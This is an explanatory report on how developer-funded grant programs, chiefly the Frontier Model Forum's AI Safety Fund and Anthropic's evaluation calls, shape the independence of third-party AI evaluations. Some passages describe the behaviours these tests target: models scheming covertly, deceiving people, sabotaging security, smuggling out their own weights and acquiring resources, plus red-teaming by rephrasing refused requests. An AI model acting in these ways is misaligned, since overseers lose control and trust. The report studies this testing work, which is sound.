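# Industry-funded grant programs for third-party AI evaluations and their independence

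## What third-party AI evaluations are and what independence from a funder means

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, together with a way of scoring the results. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models (such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), run many evaluations on their own products. A third-party evaluation is one that another organisation builds, runs or interprets. Universities, non-profit groups, specialised firms and government institutes all do this work, usually on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

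The usual argument for bringing in outsiders is that nobody should mark their own exam. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But developers often pay the outsiders too. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, outside evaluation typically happens when a developer invites it, or commissions it and pays for it, and the developer sets the terms either way. (Several of these authors work for evaluation organisations themselves, so they have an interest in how the money flows.)

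### What the tests look like and why they matter

The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions that experts wrote about laboratory work with viruses. Each question has several options, and more than one may be right.

In red teaming, which is less orderly, testers try to make a model do something harmful or forbidden. A tester might ask for help with a poison, get a refusal, and then try again in different words or a little at a time over a long conversation. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes both techniques. Red teaming produces a list of weaknesses, and the length of that list depends a good deal on the testers' skill.

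An uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model's help and without it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They let 77 use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, and the other 76 use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked with a harmless virus on laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

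Developers use results like these to decide what they can release. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, a developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, the developer has to add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Crossing the threshold can therefore delay the developer and cost it money. The developer reports its testing in a system card, the document it publishes with the model. An outside test makes that report more credible. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

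European law requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but developers still largely decide whether outsiders take part. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, provides for outside testing "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% on this point, partly because its leadership makes the decision.

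### Building, running and interpreting a test

Any published result depends on building a test, running it on a particular model and interpreting the outcome, and different organizations may do each job. Building the test means deciding what danger to look for, turning it into tasks and writing the scoring rule. Interpreting the outcome means saying whether a given score is alarming. Practitioners treat these jobs as separate. For example, *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers running tests but not building them or interpreting their results.

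Grant programs pay mostly for building tests. A developer can then run the finished test on its own model and report the result in its own system card, so an outsider's independence in designing a test does not extend to running it or reporting the result.

The same evaluation results can support different conclusions. In the trial that Hong and colleagues ran, 5.2% of the chatbot group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, and the difference was not significant. Yet the chatbot group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that a chatbot multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have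 missed a real effect. One reader could fairly conclude "no measurable uplift" and another "probably some uplift, size unknown", and a release decision might depend on which of them writes the summary.

The jobs also overlap. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin School, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that an evaluator may need to know a lot about how a test was developed to interpret its score. Some tests also involve trial and error to get the best performance from a particular model, so whoever builds such a test needs about as much access to the model as whoever runs it.

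### Why outsiders need money and access

Computing is the easiest cost to quantify. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for testing one agent, a model that acts over many steps with software tools, on eight benchmarks. Some benchmarks cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports over $2,200 for a single pass of one software-engineering benchmark with the most expensive of three frontier models. A company could easily afford either sum, but evaluators have to repeat the tests for every model they compare, often with several attempts at each task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that the costs have become prohibitive for independent and academic groups.

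Human trials cost even more. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour for an average of 37 four-hour sessions each. That comes to more than 22,000 paid hours, before the cost of staff, equipment and a laboratory. A study done on computers is smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 57 participants and no laboratory, but such a study cannot show whether people can do the physical lab work. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that uplift studies are relatively cheap to develop, which may be true of the design, but running one as large as Hong and colleagues' is expensive.

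Evaluators need access to a model as well as funding. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Terms of service often prohibited it, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. Even an evaluator with a secure account sees only the public version of a model, whose safeguards may hide what it could do without them. The chatbots in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, but only the developer can arrange this for a model whose inner workings are secret. Other risks arise from a developer's internal systems and practices, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that testing through external interfaces gives little insight into them.

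Developers are the obvious source of funding because they have the money and hold the models. Thurnherr and colleagues add a fairness argument that AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so they should perhaps pay most of the cost of checking them. They also warn against treating this as a reason to let companies do the checking themselves. Charitable money has filled part of the gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

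### Four ways to get an evaluation built

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways to develop AI evaluations. A government testing institute can build the evaluation itself, which protects classified information and limits developers' influence, but uses a lot of public resources and does little to help the field grow outside government. It can also hire specialists and build the evaluation jointly with them, which adds expertise but requires more coordination. Under the grant model, a public body, a foundation or an AI company funds outsiders who work independently. This suits experimental ideas and allows several teams to check one another's work, but gives the funder less control over quality. Finally, the developer can build the evaluation in-house, which offers the most expertise and access but also creates the greatest conflict of interest.

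Their choice among these depends on the risk. They favour government institutes for a test that needs classified knowledge of biological weapons and deep access to a model. For an uplift study that uses unclassified biology, they would have governments fund several outside teams and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify.

However, the grant model groups together university teams funded by a government and those funded by an AI developer. The memo's table of advantages and disadvantages lists a conflict of interest only for developers that build their own tests. The text does discuss this conflict for outside builders, who depend partly on AI companies for their income. An organisation that needs steady demand from the companies it evaluates has a reason to keep them happy. This is an argument from incentives, and how far it holds will depend on the terms of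 the arrangement.

### Five questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent when they can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests and sustain their work over time. The paper distinguishes authority over design from authority over computing, funding and model access. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions.

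Kalkar and colleagues come at the matter from the developer's side. Frontier companies, they write, largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. With model access added, their list turns into five questions that one can put to any funding arrangement:

1. Who pays? This includes free computing and staff time as well as cash.
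2. Who chooses the topics?
3. Who chooses the recipients? A funder can hand this decision to outside reviewers and still keep control of the topics.
4. Who controls access to the models, and can that party withdraw it?
5. Who may publish, and does anyone else have to agree first?

A funder can have influence over some parts of a study and not others. The laboratory trial had grants from the Frontier Model Forum and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, a ten-member advisory board authorised publication, and the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Although the paper was published and its results favour no particular party, an evaluator who wanted independence from funders would still have reason to ask what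 the board could have blocked.

### Influence on answers and influence on the agenda

The choice of topics deserves its own question, as a hypothetical grant shows. Suppose a developer sets aside $5 million for outside evaluations and publishes a call for proposals, which states what work it will fund and on what terms. The call is for tests of whether models help people make biological weapons. One university team proposes a benchmark of virology questions. Another proposes to study whether long conversations with a chatbot make lonely teenagers lonelier. The developer rejects the second proposal because it falls outside the call, even though the topic is reasonable to study.

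The virology team receives $400,000, and the developer can't see the work before publication or change it. The team publishes its finding that the developer's newest model does alarmingly well on the benchmark. The developer adds safeguards and cites the benchmark in its system card. Nobody has altered the results, but a year later there is a good public test for one risk and none for the other, because the developer chose which one to fund.

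This second kind of influence, called agenda-setting, determines which questions researchers study without changing the answers. The usual research safeguards do not prevent it. Hong and colleagues, for example, registered their main measure before the trial began and kept assessors from knowing which group each participant was in. Such steps make it hard for anyone, including funders, to distort a finding, but they cannot show whether the money would have been better spent on another study.

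The effects may also spread well beyond the grant. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and steer later research. It also considers it plausible that benchmarks influence where funders put their money, what companies red-team and which failures regulators notice, though it doesn't measure this influence.

Setting a research agenda is not in itself misconduct. Every funder, including governments and charities, has to choose what to fund, and evaluating biological weapons risks may well be the right choice. But a developer, unlike most other funders, has a commercial interest in which of its products' faults become measurable. This influence can't be seen in any single paper, so evidence for it has to come from counting which topics a whole field studies and which it leaves out.

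### Grants, contracts, pooled funds and equity

The form of funding determines the answers to some of the five questions in advance. A grant supports work that the recipient has proposed, and the recipient normally keeps control of the method and the findings. The funder has the most influence when it chooses recipients, and it regains influence when the money runs out and a recipient applies again. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, but free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may be able to take them back.

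Under a contract, a developer specifies and buys a service, often for internal use and on its own timetable. Kalkar and colleagues see repeat business as the main danger, because evaluators have an incentive to be lenient if developers can switch to another evaluator.

A pooled fund collects money from several contributors and pays it out through one administrator. The AI Safety Fund, linked to the Frontier Model Forum, is the leading example among AI developers, and Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a larger fund devoted to assessments. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. It does less to limit the influence of interests that all the contributors share, such as a preference for studying some risks over others, unless someone other than the contributors chooses the topics.

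An evaluator who owns equity in a developer gains when the company's value rises, whether or not they do any work and whatever the terms of a particular study. A promise that they can publish freely doesn't remove that financial interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that anyone who holds direct equity in a company, or has an immediate family member who does, should take no part in evaluating it.

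## The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety and security of frontier models. It consults experts at its member companies to publish guidance on testing, and it makes grants. Most of its known grants have come from the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund that pays outside researchers to study the risks of frontier models and build evaluations of them.

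The Frontier Model Forum's guidance and the fund's grants overlap in some of their subjects. In December 2024 the Forum published definitions for evaluations of biological risk, and a firm that the fund had supported later used its definition of a benchmark. In July 2026 the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* set out preliminary concerns about AI agents that operate specialised biological software, a subject on which the fund had invited research in 2024. The industry's own body therefore helps to define a risk and also pays for tests of it. This particular concern did not originate with the Forum, however, as the fund's 2024 call for proposals cited work on biological software from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

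### The launch in 2023 and the first grants

The Forum launched the fund in October 2023 with over $10 million from the four companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gave only the total in its launch statement, so it is unclear how much the companies contributed and how financially dependent the fund is on them.

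The Forum also expected further contributions from other partners. Its current web page for the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, still lists the total as "$10 million+" and the same donors, except that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, replaces Eric Schmidt.

The launch statement tied the fund to voluntary commitments that the Forum's members had made at the White House earlier in 2023. One was to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling it. Although a grant helps outsiders look for vulnerabilities, it doesn't stop a company from suspending their accounts.

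The Forum initially gave the job of running the fund to the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. An advisory committee was to support Meridian's work. Its members would include independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies, so developers had a voice in the fund from the beginning. The launch statement did not specify whether the committee would choose recipients or only advise on them.

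The Forum promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first open call came thirteen months after the launch. The Forum announced the first round of grants in April 2024, in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. These grants went to researchers whom the fund had approached to develop new methods for evaluating frontier models, including benchmarks and red teaming. Inviting researchers is quick, and it makes sense in a field with few qualified teams. But it also gives whoever chooses them complete control over who can take part, and that person can exclude researchers with unwelcome ideas before they have a chance to apply.

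The Forum said the fund would name these recipients in July 2024 and publish their results on its website. The recipients included SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Nemesys Insights, a research firm. Both had finished benchmarks by June 2025, when the Forum described their work in its *Latest from the FMF*.

### Three open calls

The fund opened separate calls for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity in November 2024 and on AI agents in December 2024. Each call lists examples of suitable research, and applicants may also propose other relevant work in that field.

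The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity (the initials stand for "request for proposals") has six topics. Four of them ask for evaluations:

- whether a language model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon from normal oversight
- whether it makes biological design software more dangerous
- how far its skills as a research assistant would carry over to misuse
- whether it knows how people might get round the controls on dangerous pathogens

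The other two call for safeguards, one to reliably remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model and the other to stop people from tampering with models that anyone can download.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity is mostly about measurement. It calls for tests of whether models can find new vulnerabilities, adapt existing attack code and automate complex attacks. It also calls for forecasts of AI's effect on cybersecurity and for evaluations of phishing and other social engineering, which the fund wanted technical researchers to design with psychologists. For uplift studies, it calls for participants who represent the relevant backgrounds, and suggests that comparison groups could have ordinary software, internet access or an expert coach instead of a model. A comparison with an expert coach would show whether a model offers anything that a determined person could not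 get from a good teacher.

Much of the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents is about building things such as cryptographic identities for agents, records of authorised changes to them and better ways for people to oversee them. Companies that sell agents to businesses would probably need some of this anyway. The RFP also covers unexpected behaviour by agents and tests of watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated media.

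Two of the calls, on biosecurity and on agents, come with suggested reading that includes papers by Anthropic and OpenAI alongside work by academics and think tanks. This is a mild form of agenda-setting, and it is hard to avoid because developers publish so much of the field's research.

The fund planned a total of eight to ten grants for biosecurity and cybersecurity, each worth $350,000 to $600,000, and was willing to make more if it received enough good proposals. The call for proposals on AI agents set a limit of $500,000. Every project had to finish within a year.

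Like the lists of topics, these limits influence what researchers study. If participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had been paid $20 an hour, their pay alone would have come to about $450,000, most of the largest grant available. A benchmark of expert-written questions should fit the budget far more easily. A one-year project also can't follow effects that build up over several years, and a team that wants to keep its benchmark up to date has to find new funding.

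All three calls use the same eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Applicants needed a plan for getting feedback from other researchers and a procedure for handling dangerous findings. The fund preferred open-source results but accepted limits on access where openness could cause harm. It published no weights for the criteria, so applicants couldn't tell how far a strong plan for open publication could offset a limited track record. None of the criteria concerns an applicant's independence from developers, which a separate policy covers.

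The fund also told applicants that, with their permission, it might pass strong proposals to other philanthropists. This could help a good project get funding elsewhere if the fund could not support it, but it could also let the preferences of one set of reviewers influence other philanthropists' grants.

### What the rule about deployed models leaves out

The cybersecurity and agents calls require projects to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". The biosecurity call is broader, allowing work on frontier models, their applications or relevant tools such as biological design software. In April 2024 the Forum had been stricter, saying that the fund would support only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art general-purpose models. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls refer applicants to the Forum's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose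 model that outperforms all models widely deployed for at least a year.

A deployed version is one that people outside the company can use. Suppose a university team wins a grant to find out whether a model can write working attack code. The team can test the version that customers have. On a plain reading of the rule, it can't use the grant to test the same model a month before release, when a bad result might still delay the launch. It can't test a model that the company uses only internally, or a version without the usual safeguards, which would show what a thief might be able to do with the model. It also can't follow a model through training to see when a dangerous ability first appears.

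The rule is practical because outsiders can test a public model without a special agreement, other teams can repeat the work, and the company doesn't have to share any secrets. The fund also couldn't promise more, since Meridian had no models to offer. The calls offer money but don't mention model access or computing credits, so grantees had to work under the developers' ordinary terms of service or negotiate better ones.

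A result about a deployed model comes too late to affect the decision to release it. It can influence the next release only if the developer runs the same test on the next model, in which case the developer is again doing the testing and reporting the score. The rule therefore left testing before release to the developers and any outsiders they chose to invite.

### The written safeguards

All three calls required applicants to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and to confirm that they could sign its grant agreement. The calls link to both documents but do not summarise them. A grant agreement can let the funder see a draft before publication or ask for a delay, and it can set out who owns the results and when the funder may stop paying. Evaluators who want to be free to publish therefore have reason to check these terms before considering the size of the grant.

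A good conflict-of-interest policy for this fund would have to deal with applicants who have financial ties to a developer and keep a developer's employees away from proposals to test that developer's products. The second requirement is important because the advisory committee included experts from AI companies. The calls mention the policy only as a condition for applicants.

Each call also states that "the AISF is independent of its funders" and that critical views of the funders will not rule out a grant. This written commitment gives critics some reason to apply and something to cite afterwards. But it covers applicants' opinions, and an evaluator is more likely to get into trouble over a topic or a finding. Reviewers could reject an embarrassing study for weak "relevance" or "impact" without penalizing the applicant's views. The fund later rejected about nine in ten proposals, so no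 single rejection would show whether it had kept this commitment.

### From an outside administrator to the industry body

The claim to independence rested largely on Meridian. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page *AI Safety Fund* described the fund as "administered independently". On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis, citing less work and a poor funding climate for American non-profits after recent policy changes. It planned to lay off most of its staff, move projects to other organisations where possible and finish by the end of September. Nothing in its notice suggests a dispute over the fund or pressure from developers.

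The Forum took over the fund and has managed it directly since. A notice on the fund's website at the time presented the change as an advantage, citing the Forum's close connection to leading developers and its ability to match research to new priorities in AI safety.

Forum staff can find out which tests the companies lack, and they are better placed than a consultancy to ask for access to a model, so the fund may well be better at producing useful safety research quickly under the Forum. However, the change clearly made the evaluations less independent, because four of the eight named donors founded the organisation that now runs the fund, and the recipients test those donors' products. The 2024 statement that the fund is independent of its funders is no longer accurate. On its current page, the Forum calls the research independent but no longer says the same of the administration.

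The change also makes it unclear who chose the second round of recipients. Applications closed in January 2025, Meridian announced its closure in May, and the Forum named the winners in December. The Forum mentions a rigorous review process but doesn't identify the reviewers or explain whether Meridian had already made the decisions. It also hasn't said whether the advisory committee continued after the move. Another non-profit could perhaps have taken over the fund, but finding one would have taken time, and more than a hundred applicants were already waiting.

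### The second round

On 11 December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, a success rate of less than 11%. The average grant was at least $455,000, and no more than $600,000 if the fund kept to the limits in its calls for proposals.

| Main risk | Recipient | Subject of the grant | Kind of work |
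|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect threats from mimetic proteins | Safeguard |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming | Evaluation |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments | Evaluation |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that might lead to large-scale harm | Evaluation |
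| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI | Evaluation |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS" | Evaluation |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that can operate a computer | Evaluation |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals | Safeguard |
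| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Safeguard |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in groups of interacting models | Study of behaviour |
| General | FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their adversaries | Evaluation |

The Forum published only project titles, so the first and last columns are partly guesswork. The FutureHouse and SecureBio projects count as biosecurity because both organisations work on biology, although neither title mentions it. "ICS" usually stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, so the Nemesys Insights project is probably about cybersecurity.

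By this classification, four grants went to biosecurity, three to cybersecurity, three to AI agents and one to a general question. Seven of the 11 appear to be evaluations. No title mentions AI-generated media, although the agents call invited such work and the Forum listed synthetic content among the subjects of its calls. Perhaps nobody submitted a good proposal, or the reviewers preferred other topics. No grants went to work on discrimination or users' mental health, which no call had requested.

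SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both received second grants from the fund. Both had delivered a finished benchmark the first time, so the fund may have been rewarding good work. But these evaluators could reasonably see the fund as a continuing source of income, and the developers' own association has managed it since 2025.

The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It hasn't said how much is left. The second round used roughly half of the original sum, and the first round and running costs used an unstated part of the rest. If the Forum now specifies the projects itself, it will have more control over the topics than it had under the open calls, which let applicants suggest their own. The fund's page lists no news after the December 2025 announcement. Most second-round projects should finish around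 the end of 2026, given the one-year limit.

### What the money has produced

The fund's best-known product is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The test had 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, when the Forum described it in June 2025. SecureBio made it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

People outside the fund use the virology test. Hong and colleagues consulted models' scores on it and two other benchmarks when choosing the chatbots for their trial. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* used the test to assess a new model, Beam, and placed it among the highest performers on virology knowledge. This result is not reassuring, so developer money has at least not produced a test that makes every model look harmless.

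The same report shows how much control the people running a test still have. SecureBio wrote the benchmark's questions, but the people who reported on Beam decided which ones counted. By the report's count, the full benchmark now has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and Beam answered only the other 107. The report discloses this and warns readers not to treat the score as a result for the whole benchmark.

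Nemesys Insights, working with another firm, Frontier Design Group, took a different approach to biological risk. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's score on a long list of unconnected questions can understate the risk. A model might fail 75% of the questions, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. They also object that existing benchmarks give too little attention to unskilled attackers, who have more to gain from a model's help than a state's scientists do, and to steps in an attack that involve no biology, such as keeping it secret.

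Their alternative starts by dividing a bacterial attack into broad categories of activity, then into smaller elements and specific tasks. For each task, they list the questions an attacker might ask and write the exact prompts to give a model. Because every prompt belongs to a task, an evaluator can see which tasks a model would help with most. The aim is to find answers that an ordinary search would not provide. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark was generated, and *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) covers its implementation. The Forum puts the final number of prompts at about 1,000.

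Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who writes such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the tests depend on past cases and deduction. They also say that frontier models gave a lot of operational help in their own earlier experiments, but non-disclosure and security issues prevent them from giving details, so readers have to take this on trust. An evaluator's other work can thus restrict what it may publish, whatever the terms of a particular grant.

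The bacterial benchmark was complete by June 2025, but the Forum said then that publication had to wait for an information hazard review, a check for details that might help an attacker. The papers came out that December. Half a year seems reasonable for material of this kind, but the Forum did not say who was carrying out the review. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay is for safety or for a funder's convenience.

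Other grants are harder to trace. FutureHouse received one for benchmarks on experimental design. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, some of which involve planning experiments, and three of its authors are affiliated with FutureHouse. However, most of the team works at another company, Edison Scientific, and the acknowledgements name no funder, so on this evidence the benchmark doesn't count as a product of the fund. The acknowledgements do disclose that one author is a scientific consultant at Anthropic.

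### The laboratory trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the clearest funding statement, but it was probably not part of the fund. Although the Forum described the trial alongside the fund's benchmarks in June 2025, the researchers credit the Forum rather than the fund. The trial is still relevant because it shows how the Forum behaves as a funder in its own right.

Closeness to developers probably helped the study. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank 15 employees of six developers for help with its design and operations, as well as two people from the Forum. Such contacts would also have made it easier to run the chatbots without their safety classifiers. However, every chatbot in the trial came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the researchers blocked other companies' chatbots. They had a good reason, since they picked models that did well on biology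 benchmarks. But as a result, three of the companies behind the Forum were helping to fund and design a test of their own products.

The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, which suited those companies, but Hong and colleagues did not oversell this result or play down less favorable evidence. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they warned against using it to estimate the worst case. They also reported that, among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the internet group. This difference was statistically significant, though it was one of several comparisons.

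The trial also makes results from the Virology Capabilities Test harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may overestimate how much models help in a real laboratory, partly because experts write the questions and a novice might not know what to ask. The Forum thus helped to fund both the benchmark and a study that casts some doubt on its practical meaning. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from SecureBio, Scale AI and two universities, found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. SecureBio had already received two grants from the fund, which evidently did not stop it from publishing an uncomfortable result.

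The arrangements for publishing the trial are less satisfactory. In June 2025 the Forum announced that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. It did not mention the two funders' seats on the board, which Hong and colleagues later disclosed. The Forum should not have called the board independent when it included the funder, even though two members out of ten could not have won a majority vote alone.

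## Anthropic's calls for outside evaluations in 2024 and 2026

Besides paying into the AI Safety Fund, Anthropic has announced two programs of its own for outside evaluations. On 1 July 2024 it invited proposals for tests of advanced AI models, focusing mainly on dangerous capabilities. In 2026 it offered $5 million for tests of how AI affects its users' wellbeing. It announced both programs without other donors or an outside administrator, so the independence of the work depends heavily on the terms Anthropic sets.

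### AI Safety Levels and the dangers to test

Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists three priorities for 2024: tests tied to the company's safety levels, broader measures of capability and safety, and tools for building evaluations. Anthropic said it started the initiative because demand for good safety tests had outgrown supply.

The safety levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specifies the safeguards required for models with certain capabilities. Anthropic wanted tests hard enough to measure the capabilities it had listed for ASL-3 and ASL-4, so an outsider's test could affect what the company had to do before a release. But Anthropic has revised the policy since 2024, and it doesn't need the consent of anyone who built a test around an earlier version.

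Anthropic listed six subjects under this priority. For cybersecurity, it wanted to know whether models could match sophisticated attackers at finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them and moving from one computer to others on the same network. It suggested puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. The puzzles had to be new, because existing ones were often too easy or had solutions online.

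For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic wanted to measure how much a model helps people create a threat and whether it can design more harmful ones. Applicants had to consider which step holds an attacker back. If that step is growing a virus in a laboratory, a quiz on textbook virology would not measure how much a model helps with it.

Anthropic wanted autonomy tests to compare models with junior, median and expert engineers at AI research. The tests would also check whether a model could acquire money and computing power, or smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Misalignment tests would look for models that have learned dangerous goals and deceive people while pursuing them, for instance by sabotaging an organisation's security.

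Anthropic gave less guidance on manipulation and other national security risks, so applicants would have helped define these risks as well as build the tests. For manipulation, it asked for a theory of how persuasive models would worsen disinformation and a way to separate the model's contribution from other factors. Applicants who proposed national security tests had to supply detailed accounts of how various attackers might misuse a model and connect those accounts to something measurable.

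### Science, society and tools

Besides tests for dangers, Anthropic offered to fund tens of thousands of new science questions and longer research tasks, hard enough to challenge graduate students. They would cover skills such as forming hypotheses and working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, as well as the tacit knowledge that people normally acquire only through an apprenticeship in a lab. The company also sought tests in more languages. It wanted better tests of classifiers too, because a filter that can't tell a dangerous answer from an ordinary chemistry lesson will either miss threats or block harmless lessons.

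Anthropic covered effects on society in a single sentence. It invited tests of bias, discrimination, over-reliance, dependence, attachment, psychological influence, economic impacts and homogenisation. Homogenisation presumably means that people who use the same models tend to write and think alike.

Anthropic based its proposals for tools on its experience building tests. Few people combine deep knowledge of a subject with skill in coding and AI, so the company wanted software that would let experts such as virologists write good tests without programming. It also wanted large collections of sample answers with correct scores, to check whether one model can reliably grade another's answers.

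Finally, Anthropic hoped to conduct regular uplift trials with thousands of participants. If 2,000 people each worked as long as the participants in the laboratory trial did, at $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $5.9 million, though many tasks would take far less time than laboratory work. Anthropic offered to fund networks of motivated participants and software for running the trials. It seems to have meant to run the trials itself, with outsiders supplying only the participants and software.

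### Ten features of a good evaluation

Anthropic also told applicants what, in its experience, makes an evaluation good:

1. It is hard enough for the capabilities in ASL-3 or ASL-4, or for human experts.
2. The model has not seen it in training.
3. It runs efficiently, with automation where possible and little setting up.
4. It has many tasks, preferably 1,000 or 10,000 and not 100, although a small test of high quality also has value.
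5. Experts in the subject write or review it.
6. It uses formats other than multiple choice, such as practical tasks or human trials.
7. It includes the scores of human experts for comparison.
8. Its builders document how they made it and what its limits are, so that others can reproduce it.
9. Its builders begin with one to five questions and read a model's answers before they write more.
10. A high score would convince experts that a major incident could happen.

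Much of this is good practice for any evaluator, whoever pays. However, the preference for large, automated tests has the side effect of favouring risks that people can turn into thousands of short tasks, such as hacking or knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Someone studying how attachment to a chatbot develops over six months would find it hard to meet the third and fourth points, even though Anthropic had listed attachment as a subject.

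The tenth point is the most demanding, and Anthropic admitted that tests rarely meet it. When models had scored highly, experts had usually concluded that the result was not worrying. The tests may have been poor measures of real danger, as the laboratory trial gives some reason to think. But experts could also be raising their threshold for concern each time a model reaches it. A developer that pays for a test, runs it and decides whether the score is alarming has an obvious interest in deciding that it isn't. It could address this suspicion by publishing the score it would consider alarming before it runs the test.

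### Pilots, purchases and advice

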